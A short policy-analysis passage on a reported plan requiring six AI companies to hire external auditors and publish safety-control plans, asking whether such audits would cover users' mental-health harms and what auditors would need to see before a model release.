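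It is unclear from public accounts of the plan whether the auditors will examine harm to users' mental health. The companies also have to publish a plan for technical safety controls by the end of the year. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) describes that plan as covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and other areas, without naming mental health. "Model safety" is broad enough to include suicide and delusions, but a company could also interpret it as covering only catastrophic risks.

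These commitments bear more directly on the release decision than the companion-chatbot laws do, because an auditor could examine how a company tests a model and who approves it. To protect vulnerable users, the auditor would need to see test results from long conversations about suicide and delusions before a launch, along with any A/B test that favours the new version. The auditor would also need to report to a board member who could delay the release. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has little reason to ask for such an audit unless the accord requires it.
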